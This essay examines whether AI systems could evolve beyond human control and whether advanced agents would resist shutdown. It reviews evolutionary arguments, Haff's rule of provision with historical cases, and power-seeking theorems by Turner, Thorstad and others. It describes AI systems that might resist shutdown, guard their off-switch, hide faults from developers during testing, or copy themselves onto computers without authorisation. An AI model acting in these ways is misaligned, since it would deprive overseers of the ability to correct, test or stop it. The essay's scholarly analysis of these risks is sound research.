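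Hendrycks could reply that breeders can choose their animals and still get traits nobody wanted. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that keeps an AI system because it is useful may also be keeping the one it would find hardest to remove. Darwin called a related process "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich mention it but mostly contrast deliberate breeding with blind selection. Much of the choice among commercial AI systems probably falls between the two.

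### Who does the selecting?

The dispute is therefore about who or what decides which AI systems spread, and which traits that process rewards. Boudry made a similar point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise treats the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as forces that determine which models people use, ban or copy.

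*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Some AI developers already use evolutionary methods, such as generating many variants of a model or its instructions and keeping the best. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes these methods as domesticated, because people define the tests and decide what to keep.

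He also argued in a published commentary that Müller and his co-authors had overstated how close the danger was. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 test runs have less than a one-in-ten chance of catching it.

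Deception would make testing harder still, since an AI system that knew what its developers were looking for could hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich had replied that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to a purely Darwinian argument, but deception could also emerge from training, as Boudry has proposed. Müller and colleagues argue that deception of either origin would give a system leverage over people. The system might then gain other abilities, including copying itself with inherited variations, and so begin to evolve outside human control. Boudry and Friederich concede that people harmed by a deceptive AI would take little comfort in knowing that natural selection was not to blame. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society's website, adds that people have never bred an animal more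 intelligent than themselves, so the record of domestication may be a poor guide.

The two sides agree that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say such systems would have "gone feral", as a farm animal does when it escapes and breeds on its own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone also isn't enough for natural selection, because Lewontin's conditions require the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. But the experiments do show that human control over copying depends on security measures that can fail.

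AI systems might also select their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models evolving systems that generate and choose their own variants, and finds that they can adapt faster than under natural selection alone if they learn well enough. Boudry and Friederich had foreseen this and argued that such selection would not be blind, since an intelligent system would plan its successors. They seem right, but this offers people little reassurance. Dogs became obedient because human breeders wanted obedience, whereas an AI system might select its successors for other traits.

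On present evidence, Boudry and Friederich describe ordinary AI development better than Hendrycks does, because companies still decide which models to train and sell. But those companies may not want what other people want. A developer that selects for sales may produce systems that please customers but harm other people, as a factory can satisfy its buyers while polluting the air downwind. Races between developers could increase the pressure to neglect such harms.

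It is also unclear how anyone would tell when human control had lapsed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system it operates in. That seems sensible, because a model that cannot copy itself might still spread with little human choice if other software automatically copied, altered and redeployed whichever version earned the most.

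## If a system benefits people, does it serve them?

Anyone who thinks large technological systems serve themselves has to explain why people live so much longer than they did two centuries ago. The usual explanation is that these systems feed and heal people to keep them in working order, much as a haulage company oils its trucks so they don't break down.

### The rule of provision

Haff's rule of provision holds that the technosphere must keep most people able to survive and do their part. Haff (2018), in *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, extended the rule to every system, which must enable its parts to do their work and ensure that they do it. In his university example, students come because an education improves their prospects, and they put up with fees and exams because the university requires them. A student who keeps missing exams may have to leave. In his shirt example, strong thread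 and a buttonhole of the right size keep a button in place, and the button helps hold the shirt together. A button that cracks and falls off is thrown away.

"Provision" here covers more than benefit. Haff lists incentive and force as the two ways of keeping people at their tasks, so a soldier's comradeship and military discipline both count as provision. A prison that feeds its inmates and makes them sew uniforms would satisfy the rule as well as the university does. A reader of Haff's post suggested that students also come to see being a student as part of their identity, which reduces the need for incentives. Haff answered that he wanted to keep "what humans want" out of the analysis at that stage. His rule can therefore imply that most people are alive and working, but not that they like the arrangement.

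Haff has also said that food, medicine and communication bind people to the technosphere. Someone who takes insulin every day benefits from it, but cannot do without the factories and refrigerated vans that supply it. *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Mendes, 2021) describes the dependence as mutual, because the technosphere still needs human labour. But mutual dependence does not imply concern for people. In an interview where he and Hörl discussed the technosphere's autonomy, Haff described the technosphere as running "without primary regard for human concerns".

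Kaczynski (1995) had already put the idea more harshly in *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He granted that the industrial system meets many human needs, but argued that it generally does so only to the extent that this benefits the system. In his account, people get food because the system could not function if everyone starved. They get help with psychological problems when that is convenient for the system, because too many depressed or rebellious people would disrupt it. The system leaves people alone where it has nothing at stake. He wrote that it "couldn't care less what kind of music a man listens to", so long as the man studies, holds a respectable job and is not violent.

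Haff's rule sets a minimum that is close to a truism, since a system that depends on people will stop unless enough of them are alive and able to work. Kaczynski's "only" sets a maximum on how well a system treats people, which doesn't follow from Haff's rule. A restaurant has to feed its cooks well enough to work, but it may feed them far better than that because the owner likes them.

### Could anything count against it?

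The main objection to the upkeep view is that it seems to fit any outcome, which would make it useless for prediction. If a clinic opens, proponents can say the system is maintaining its workers, and if the clinic closes, they can say the workers were not worth maintaining.

Haff wrote that a system cannot be expected to go on providing for a part that stops performing. Retired people have mostly stopped performing, yet rich countries spend enormous sums on their pensions. A supporter of the upkeep view can reply that the promise of a pension keeps younger people at work, or that pensioners would otherwise cause political trouble. Either may be true, but if the supporter is ready to find some such use for every benefit, including the morphine a hospital gives to a dying patient, then nothing about pensions or hospitals could count as evidence against the view.

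The way to give it content is to look at cases where the benefit to people and the advantage to the system come apart, or to work out what would happen if they did. There are two things to ask:

1. Would the benefit continue if it stopped helping the system?
2. Would the people running the system drop a harm that helps it?

If both answers are no, the system probably benefits people only because doing so helps keep it running. A yes to either means that someone's welfare has some influence on the system apart from helping it persist. The same reasoning applies in the example of the mouse and the cheese.

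The test has two weaknesses. First, a benefit may end because the system can no longer provide it, rather than out of indifference. A bankrupt firm cannot keep paying good wages even if its owner wants to. Second, the system may gain from a benefit in ways that are distant or hard to see. A company that gives up revenue today may be protecting its reputation, and an observer could mistake this for kindness.

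### Farm animals

Farm animals come closest to a pure case of upkeep. A dairy farmer gives cows feed, shelter, veterinary care and protection from predators, and may well be fond of them. But a cow that could live for twenty years usually goes to slaughter at about five or six, when her milk or fertility declines. Male chicks of egg-laying breeds will never lay and don't grow fast enough to be worth fattening, so hatcheries kill billions of them every year, mostly within a day of hatching.

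The replacement of farm horses is something like an experiment on this question. American farms had around 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s. Tractors and trucks then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners sent many to slaughter, but much of the decline happened because owners did not breed replacements. Hardly anyone had wished horses ill, but people had fed and stabled them for their work, which was no longer needed.

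Much of what keeps farm animals healthy is also profitable, but where health and profit conflict, the animals mostly do badly. For example, breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. A farmer has good reason to treat an infection that would kill the birds, but not to choose a slower-growing breed if the faster one is ready for sale sooner.

The comparison with people is limited, because the animals are the product and can't quit or complain publicly. The law can still change how they are treated. Germany banned the routine killing of male chicks from 2022, and hatcheries there turned to methods such as identifying the sex of the embryo in the egg. They changed because voters and legislators cared about chicks, not because live male chicks had become useful.

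### Five dollars a day

Henry Ford had an unusually clear business reason for introducing the five-dollar day in 1914, which was that his workers kept quitting. In 1913 his company had introduced the moving assembly line, which eventually cut the time needed to assemble a Model T chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. The work was fast and monotonous, and departures that year came to about 370 per cent of the average workforce. They fell to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915, while daily absences fell from about 10 per cent of the workforce to 2.5 per cent. The recession contributed to these declines, but Ford later called the wage one of the finest cost-cutting moves the company ever made.

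The details of the offer also suggest that it was meant to maintain the workforce. Roughly half of the five dollars was a share of profits that workers had to qualify for. They generally needed six months at the company, which gave new men a direct reason to stay. Investigators from the company's Sociological Department also visited workers at home to check that they were sober, thrifty and living respectably. The offer is a strong example of how incentive and compulsion can work together, as Haff describes.

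Ford's later wage changes are harder to interpret. In 1919 he raised the minimum to six dollars, but after wartime inflation six dollars bought much less than five had in 1914. In December 1929 he raised it again, to seven dollars, while President Hoover was urging employers to keep wages up. By 1932 the minimum was down to four. So many people in Detroit were out of work that few men would have quit, and the company no longer had to pay them extra to stay. The benefit ended when it stopped helping the company, as the upkeep view predicts. But Ford's sales had also collapsed, and even an owner devoted to his workers might have had to cut their pay.

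The assembly line itself is better evidence. Ford could have slowed it down or varied the work. Instead he paid men more to put up with it, because the line made the cars cheap. A worker's wife wrote to him in early 1914 that the five dollars was a blessing but that the line was a slave driver, and that her husband came home too exhausted to eat. It seems both that the wage did the family a great deal of good and that the company paid it to keep the line running.

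### Used by nearly everyone, unwanted by many

Ford's workers could at least compare his wage with what other employers paid. Social media users may find it harder to know what they would have without a platform, because their friends use it too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), examines whether students who use TikTok and Instagram are glad that these platforms exist.

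Economists usually estimate a product's value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. This method treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If people would dislike being the only one without the product, the amount they name will include compensation for that, which makes the product look more valuable than it is.

Suppose an app launches at a college with 100 students. Twenty-five enthusiasts would each gain $5 a month from using it, and the other 75 would each lose $2 in wasted evenings. Anyone who stays off the app misses jokes and invitations, which costs them 10 cents for every student who is on it. Once the enthusiasts have joined, staying off costs $2.50, so the others reluctantly sign up. With everyone on the app, a student who left would lose $9.90 in missed jokes and invitations. A reluctant user would get back $2 by leaving, so they would ask for $7.90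 to quit, while an enthusiast would ask for $14.90. The usual method adds up these amounts and values the app at $965 a month. Compared with having no app, however, the enthusiasts have gained $125 and the others have lost $150, so the students as a group are $25 worse off.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product even though they would be better off if nobody used it. The trap does not require anyone to be addicted or mistaken.

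The researchers tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The final sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student answered a series of questions about whether they would deactivate their account for four weeks in return for money. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that a computer would generate a real offer for one student, which would go ahead only if that student's answers showed they would take it. The researchers planned to check profiles and phone screenshots to make sure anyone they paid had really deactivated their account.

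The students considered three situations. In the first, they could deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed on. In the second, they could deactivate after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to do the same for money. In the third, they could choose whether to shut down every participating student's account, including their own. In that case the researchers would pay the others whatever they required, and the student making the choice might receive money or have to give some up.

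| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

On average, TikTok users asked for $55 to quit alone and would pay $24 to have everyone quit. Under the researchers' model, the average user would therefore be $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

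Students who didn't use TikTok were even keener to see it go. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 83 per cent of them would pay something for a campus-wide shutdown. The figure for Instagram was 56 per cent, but that sample had only 25 non-users. Among people who used a platform but wished it gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of the Instagram users and 40 per cent of the TikTok users cited. A comparison group who answered the same questions about map apps valued them highly, and only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without them. This makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology companies or misunderstood the questions.

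The dollar figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. The mass shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent would have paid for a month's shutdown, so some of them may want a month off rather than a permanent end. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest, because they founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

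Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that heavy use of a product does not show that its users are better off than they would be without it. This bears on the earlier question of whether people's own wants explain why a system lasts, since students do want to stay on Instagram, given that everyone else is there.

The study did not examine what the companies would do if a benefit stopped being profitable, or whether they would give up a profitable harm. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can profit from harm, because making life worse for people who stay away can increase demand even if the product doesn't improve. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X blocks them from reading full threads. These practices don't prove that the companies meant to make outsiders feel left out, since they also give people an ordinary reason to sign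 up. Digital addiction could also be a profitable harm. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that it drives about a third of social media use.

At least one platform appears to have given something up. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos and that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site as a result. He presented this as good for users but also said it would make the business stronger in the long run, so the episode is consistent with the upkeep view too. It would be clear evidence against that view only if Facebook had kept the change after finding that it permanently hurt the business.

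### The baker and the migrant

Much of this would not have alarmed Adam Smith. In 1776 he observed that people expect their dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because these tradesmen look after their own interests, not because they are benevolent. A baker will soon stop baking for customers who stop paying, so the benefit fails the first half of the test. Yet nobody thinks the baker controls his customers, and his motives hardly matter if self-interest reliably leads him to make good bread.

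The second half of the test matters more to the customers. In the 1850s the physician Arthur Hill Hassall examined London bread and found that bakers routinely added alum to make loaves from poor flour look white. Customers couldn't see the alum, and a baker who left it out sold greyer bread, so competition did not drive it out. Parliament passed laws against adulterated food from 1860 onward. Smith's argument works best when buyers can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere if they don't like it. The students in the Instagram study could judge the product, but they couldn't choose a campus where their friends weren't using it.

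Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, made a bolder defence in *The Unabomber Was Right*, a reply to Kaczynski published in The Technium. The technium is Kelly's name for all technology considered as one system. He agreed with Kaczynski that it has "self-serving aspects" and tends in directions that people did not choose, and that an optional technology can become hard to refuse, as cars did. But he denied that people lose freedom overall, because they gain many more options than they give up. He wrote that Kaczynski could hoe his potatoes at any hour he liked but had little else to do.

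Kelly's best evidence is migration. All over the world, young people leave mountain villages for cities, although they know they will miss their families and the clean air. Kelly thought it implausible that they had been bewitched, since the only force acting on them in the mountains was poverty. Because migrants usually know village life at first hand, their choice to leave seems a strong point against Kaczynski, who treated the losses as decisive.

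Kelly went further and wrote that "our continued embrace of more technology is further proof" that people have weighed the gains and losses. The social media study shows why this doesn't follow. We would expect people to keep using a technology whether they were gaining from it or trapped by it. Even migration can be a trap. When enough young families leave a village, the school closes and the bus stops running, and someone who then moves to the city may wish that nobody had gone. The first families to leave are better evidence for Kelly, because they chose the city while the village was still intact.

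A count of choices also leaves out what the choices are worth and who gets them. Kelly, who worked from home and hiked in the mountains most afternoons, has gained more from the technium than a person who assembles phones on a night shift.

### Mutual, conditional or secured by rights

A system can "benefit people" in several senses. A benefit is mutual if both sides are better off than they would be without it. It is conditional if it lasts only as long as it helps the provider. It is secured by rights if people can insist on it even when providing it no longer pays. Adam Smith's baker provides a benefit that is both mutual and conditional, which is fine as long as there is another bakery nearby. Whether Instagram's benefit is mutual depends on the comparison. A reluctant student is better off using it than being the only one to leave, but worse off than if the campus had never had it.

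Conditional benefits are most worrying where people depend on a single provider. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Farm families wanted power as much as anyone, but private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. From 1935 the federal government lent money to cooperatives, which built many of the lines the utilities had declined to build. The grid came to serve farmers only after people outside the utilities changed how lines were financed and who built them.

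Legal rights can protect a household that a utility would rather drop. Many American states restrict utilities from cutting off customers who fall behind on their bills in winter, at least if they are elderly, ill or poor. During those months, the household keeps its heat even though the utility loses money supplying it. Utilities would not need a law to make them do what already suited them, so supporters of the upkeep view can't easily explain the rule as a way to spare utilities a scandal. Other customers often pay part of the cost through their own bills.

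Somebody also has to enforce a right. German chicks rely entirely on people who care about them, while Ford's workers had more power of their own. In April 1941 they shut down his largest plant with a strike, and that June the company signed its first contract with their union. The contract set wages by written agreement instead of leaving them to Ford's judgement about what kept men at work. The workers could win this contract because the company still needed them to build its cars.

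## Why would almost any goal give an AI agent a reason to keep running?

Several researchers expect a capable AI agent to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't finish what it was doing. Ford's managers had salaries to lose if the company failed, and the officials of Michels's socialist party had posts to lose, but an AI agent has nothing like that at stake. The researchers' argument requires only that the agent have a goal and understand enough about the world to see what would get in the way. The agent doesn't have to fear death.

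### Chess, coffee and paperclips

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play chess. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but it can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats a short version associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

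Omohundro and Bostrom thought survival was one of several things that help an agent achieve almost any final goal. An agent also has reason to protect the goal itself. Omohundro's example was an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it to enjoy burning them. The agent has a reason to prevent the change because the result would be a disaster by its present standards. Self-improvement and extra resources are useful too. A chess-playing agent wins more games if it gets better at chess, and extra computers let it consider more moves. The same reasoning applies to an agent that only wants to make paperclips, the standard example in this literature.

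An agent values survival only as a means to its goal, much as a company's directors may value independence as a means to theirs. It may have no reason to keep running once its job is finished, or if it expects its replacement to do the job better. Bostrom pointed out that a program that can copy itself need not place much value on any one copy, as long as something continues to pursue the same goal.

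In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected that animals want to survive because they evolved to, and that machines have no such history. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers that the argument that AI might seek power rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on a comparison with humans. Carlsmith takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that no one was trying to make evolved creatures that don't seek power, but developers can try to make AI that doesn't, and this may not be very hard.

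Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains two claims. The first is that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that these things are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two because an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. For example, a person who could use a bank's money may still not rob the bank. The mathematical work mostly concerns the first claim.

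### A switch and ten outcomes

Suppose an agent can either turn itself off or stay on and then bring about any one of nine other outcomes. Whatever it chooses is permanent. We don't know what the agent values, so we give each of the ten outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best in one draw in ten. In the other nine, the agent has a reason to keep running, whichever outcome it values most, because it has to stay on to get it.

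Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in AI research that consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number for how much the agent values being there. Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount rate is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward.

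Researchers normally fix the rewards and look for the best policy. Turner and colleagues instead fixed the states and actions, and asked what the best policies have in common as the rewards vary. They defined the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the most that the agent could earn from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and γ is the discount rate. V* is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The fraction at the front converts a total over endless future steps into an amount per step.

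In the example, an agent that is shut down collects the same random value forever. Such values average 0.5, so shutdown has a power of 0.5. An agent that stays on can collect the best of nine random values, which averages 0.9.

### What "most" means in the theorem

Unlike random draws, real goals don't treat all ten outcomes alike, so Turner and colleagues counted relabellings instead. A relabelling takes any reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards. Ten different rewards can be assigned to ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and 362,880 of those put the highest reward on shutdown, which is again one in ten.

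The proof works by pairing goals. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of, say, the fourth outcome makes the fourth outcome best instead. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, and in this example it has nine, one for each outcome in which the agent stays on.

The general result applies to an agent that seeks to maximize its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in shutdown or in at least one other state. For any reward function, at least as many relabellings (reassignments of its rewards among the states) make it best to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown best. If there are two or more alternatives to shutdown, then for at least some reward functions, strictly more relabellings favour staying on. Because an agent can't leave shutdown, it has to avoid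 shutdown to end up anywhere else.

Turner and colleagues applied this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player is caught, the game stays on its final screen. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play. Under most reward functions, it is therefore best not to die straight away, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

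The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent that stays on must pass through a waiting room before reaching any of the nine outcomes. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the waiting room with shutdown, and if its values are random, it prefers shutdown half the time. The result also depends on shutdown being permanent. An agent that expects its owner to switch it back on tomorrow loses only a day by shutting down, which may matter very little to it.

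Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved their results only for optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that farsighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. In one of their own examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, so the results call for caution even within the model.

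### Ninety-one ways to count sheep

Thorstad criticised this line of work in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his later article raises three objections to the theorem. One concerns how the model represents shutdown. Instead of a single off state, designers could give the agent a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can move between but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and nine outcomes remain outside it, the best of the hundred will be in Dreamland for 91% of randomly drawn goals. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland.

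Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, and that both weaken their case. If they accept the conclusion, they must also accept that designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see all 91 states as much the same, they give up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply.

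The second reply seems right, but it weakens the theorem more than it weakens Omohundro's argument. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has no use for Dreamland, however many states it contains, because there is no coffee there. An agent has a reason to keep running if it must be running to get what it wants. That is true of most jobs people would pay an agent to do, at least until the job is finished. The theorem's count reflects this only if the states differ in ways that matter to the agent's goals.

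### Goals that training would produce

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on versions with the values rearranged. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so he did not have a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would change the count but have little effect on him. Similarly, developers don't choose an agent's goals at random.

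Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some relabellings than others. Tarsney, who uses random goals in his own proofs, explains that they represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants. On that reading, one in ten is a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about the agent. Its developers know a good deal, but their knowledge doesn't all move the estimate in the same direction. Training an agent to comply with shutdown requests makes it more likely to have goals that favour complying, while training it to complete long tasks makes it more likely that staying on will be useful.

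*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, argues that a capable agent with the wrong goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The agent would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that had led it to behave well. This would help explain how training could produce agents that seek power, but the argument has not been proven, and it assumes that the agent already has the wrong goals.

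Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't show that agents would harm anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save whales would have a reason to seek power in this sense, and people might be glad if it succeeded. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

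### Agents that fall short of the best policy

No real AI system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli, therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, which need not measure how good anything is. The procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B.

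With the ten outcomes, an agent that always chose the one it valued *least* would also end up off in only one relabelling out of ten. The tendency arises because there are more ways to stay on than to be off, and because changing the settings of the agent's decision procedure can change which outcome it picks. This kind of steering seems closer to how people use AI agents, since a user can tell the same program to book a flight or write software.

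Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" procedure that chooses A whatever the setting, and the result doesn't apply to it. This suggests that a safer agent might be one that always complied with a request to shut down, whatever task a user had given it. The number of tasks that would go better if it stayed on would then not affect its choice.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added training to the model. Many different goals would fit the rewards an agent receives in training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar call these training-compatible goals and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue into other states it has never visited. Because training never covered these states, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state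 the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that fits the training just as well. If the agent looks far enough ahead, any goal that favoured shutdown will no longer favour it after the swap. The more such states there are, the more shutdown-avoiding goals can be made from each goal that favours shutdown, and the more likely the agent is to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the compatible goals. This assumption implies that agents learn nothing from training about situations it did not include. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Thorstad says that today's leading AI systems likewise apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. This is a strong objection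 to Krakovna and Kramar's probabilities, but not to their underlying point that good behaviour in training does not by itself settle what an agent will do elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that giving agents more experience of shutdown requests during training may help.

### Turner changes his mind

In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that since most goals conflict with those of humans, "the agent would very probably resist correction". He has since become much more doubtful that the theorems support such a direct conclusion about real systems. Another researcher had told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the best possible policy in a world like ours is impossibly complex and no real program comes near it. Turner disagreed, but later said he had been very wrong and that the mistake had made his work less useful.

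Turner also came to think that the original paper confuses reward with what an agent wants. During training, reward strengthens some of a program's tendencies and weakens others. It doesn't follow that the finished program wants reward or whatever the reward was measuring. Turner thinks the 2022 paper with Tadepalli makes this mistake to a lesser degree and is more likely to apply to realistic agents. He still finds the mathematics interesting. By September 2024, he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI with human aims. He has also said there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task.

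### What the formal results establish

The theorems show that staying on is useful for most goals in models where an agent can reach more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, and where no goal is favoured in advance. They make the part of Bostrom's thesis about usefulness precise, and show that the conclusion doesn't depend on giving machines human instincts. They don't give the probability that a particular AI system will resist shutdown, because that would require knowing which goals training produces and how the agent weighs them.

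The count also leaves out how much an agent would gain by staying on. In the example with ten outcomes, suppose resisting shutdown lowers the value of staying on by 0.1, perhaps because getting round a safeguard takes effort. Shutdown is then best in about two draws in ten. If resisting lowers the value by 0.5, shutdown is best in about six in ten. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep running that is too weak to be worth acting on, and people who control the agent's surroundings can make resistance less worthwhile.

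A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley doesn't rely on counting goals. He considers an agent that can guard its shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. Under some standard assumptions about rational choice, and if the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, it guards the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses it if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change these preferences. The agent may learn from the request that a person has noticed a danger, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. He compares this to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk until he tells it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it.

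Tarsney concludes that there is at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not help much with prediction. His model is more general than Turner's because it lets an agent's goals rank final outcomes in any way. He proves that in many situations nobody can say which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, whether a laboratory or a printing press would make an agent more powerful depends on whether it wants to cure a disease or spread an idea. He thinks the claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever its goal, so an observer could tell that such power would be useful to it without knowing what it wanted.

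## Does that reason predict what advanced AI systems will do?

An agent with a reason to keep running may not act on it. Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, that things like survival and resources are useful for most goals and that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad points out that arguments for catastrophic risk from AI need a third claim, that agents are likely to pursue these things so far that humanity would permanently lose power over its future if they succeeded.

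The theorems mostly concern usefulness, so someone who wants to predict a catastrophe has to argue for pursuit and catastrophe separately.

### Why most people don't rob banks

Thorstad has many uses for money and works for a salary to get it. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would dislike ruling it, not only because they expect to fail.

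The example depends on people having several goals, and Thorstad makes the same point about shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot has two goals, to deliver parcels and to avoid hurting anyone. If its brakes start to fail, staying on helps it deliver parcels, but shutting down protects pedestrians. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal, not just that staying on is useful for deliveries. A robot that disempowered humanity might also have nobody left to send it parcels, and many other goals would suffer in such a catastrophe.

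Defenders of the catastrophe claim usually answer that AI agents may be misaligned, meaning that they have goals people didn't want them to have. An agent that didn't care about fairness or human welfare would have no scruples about the bank.

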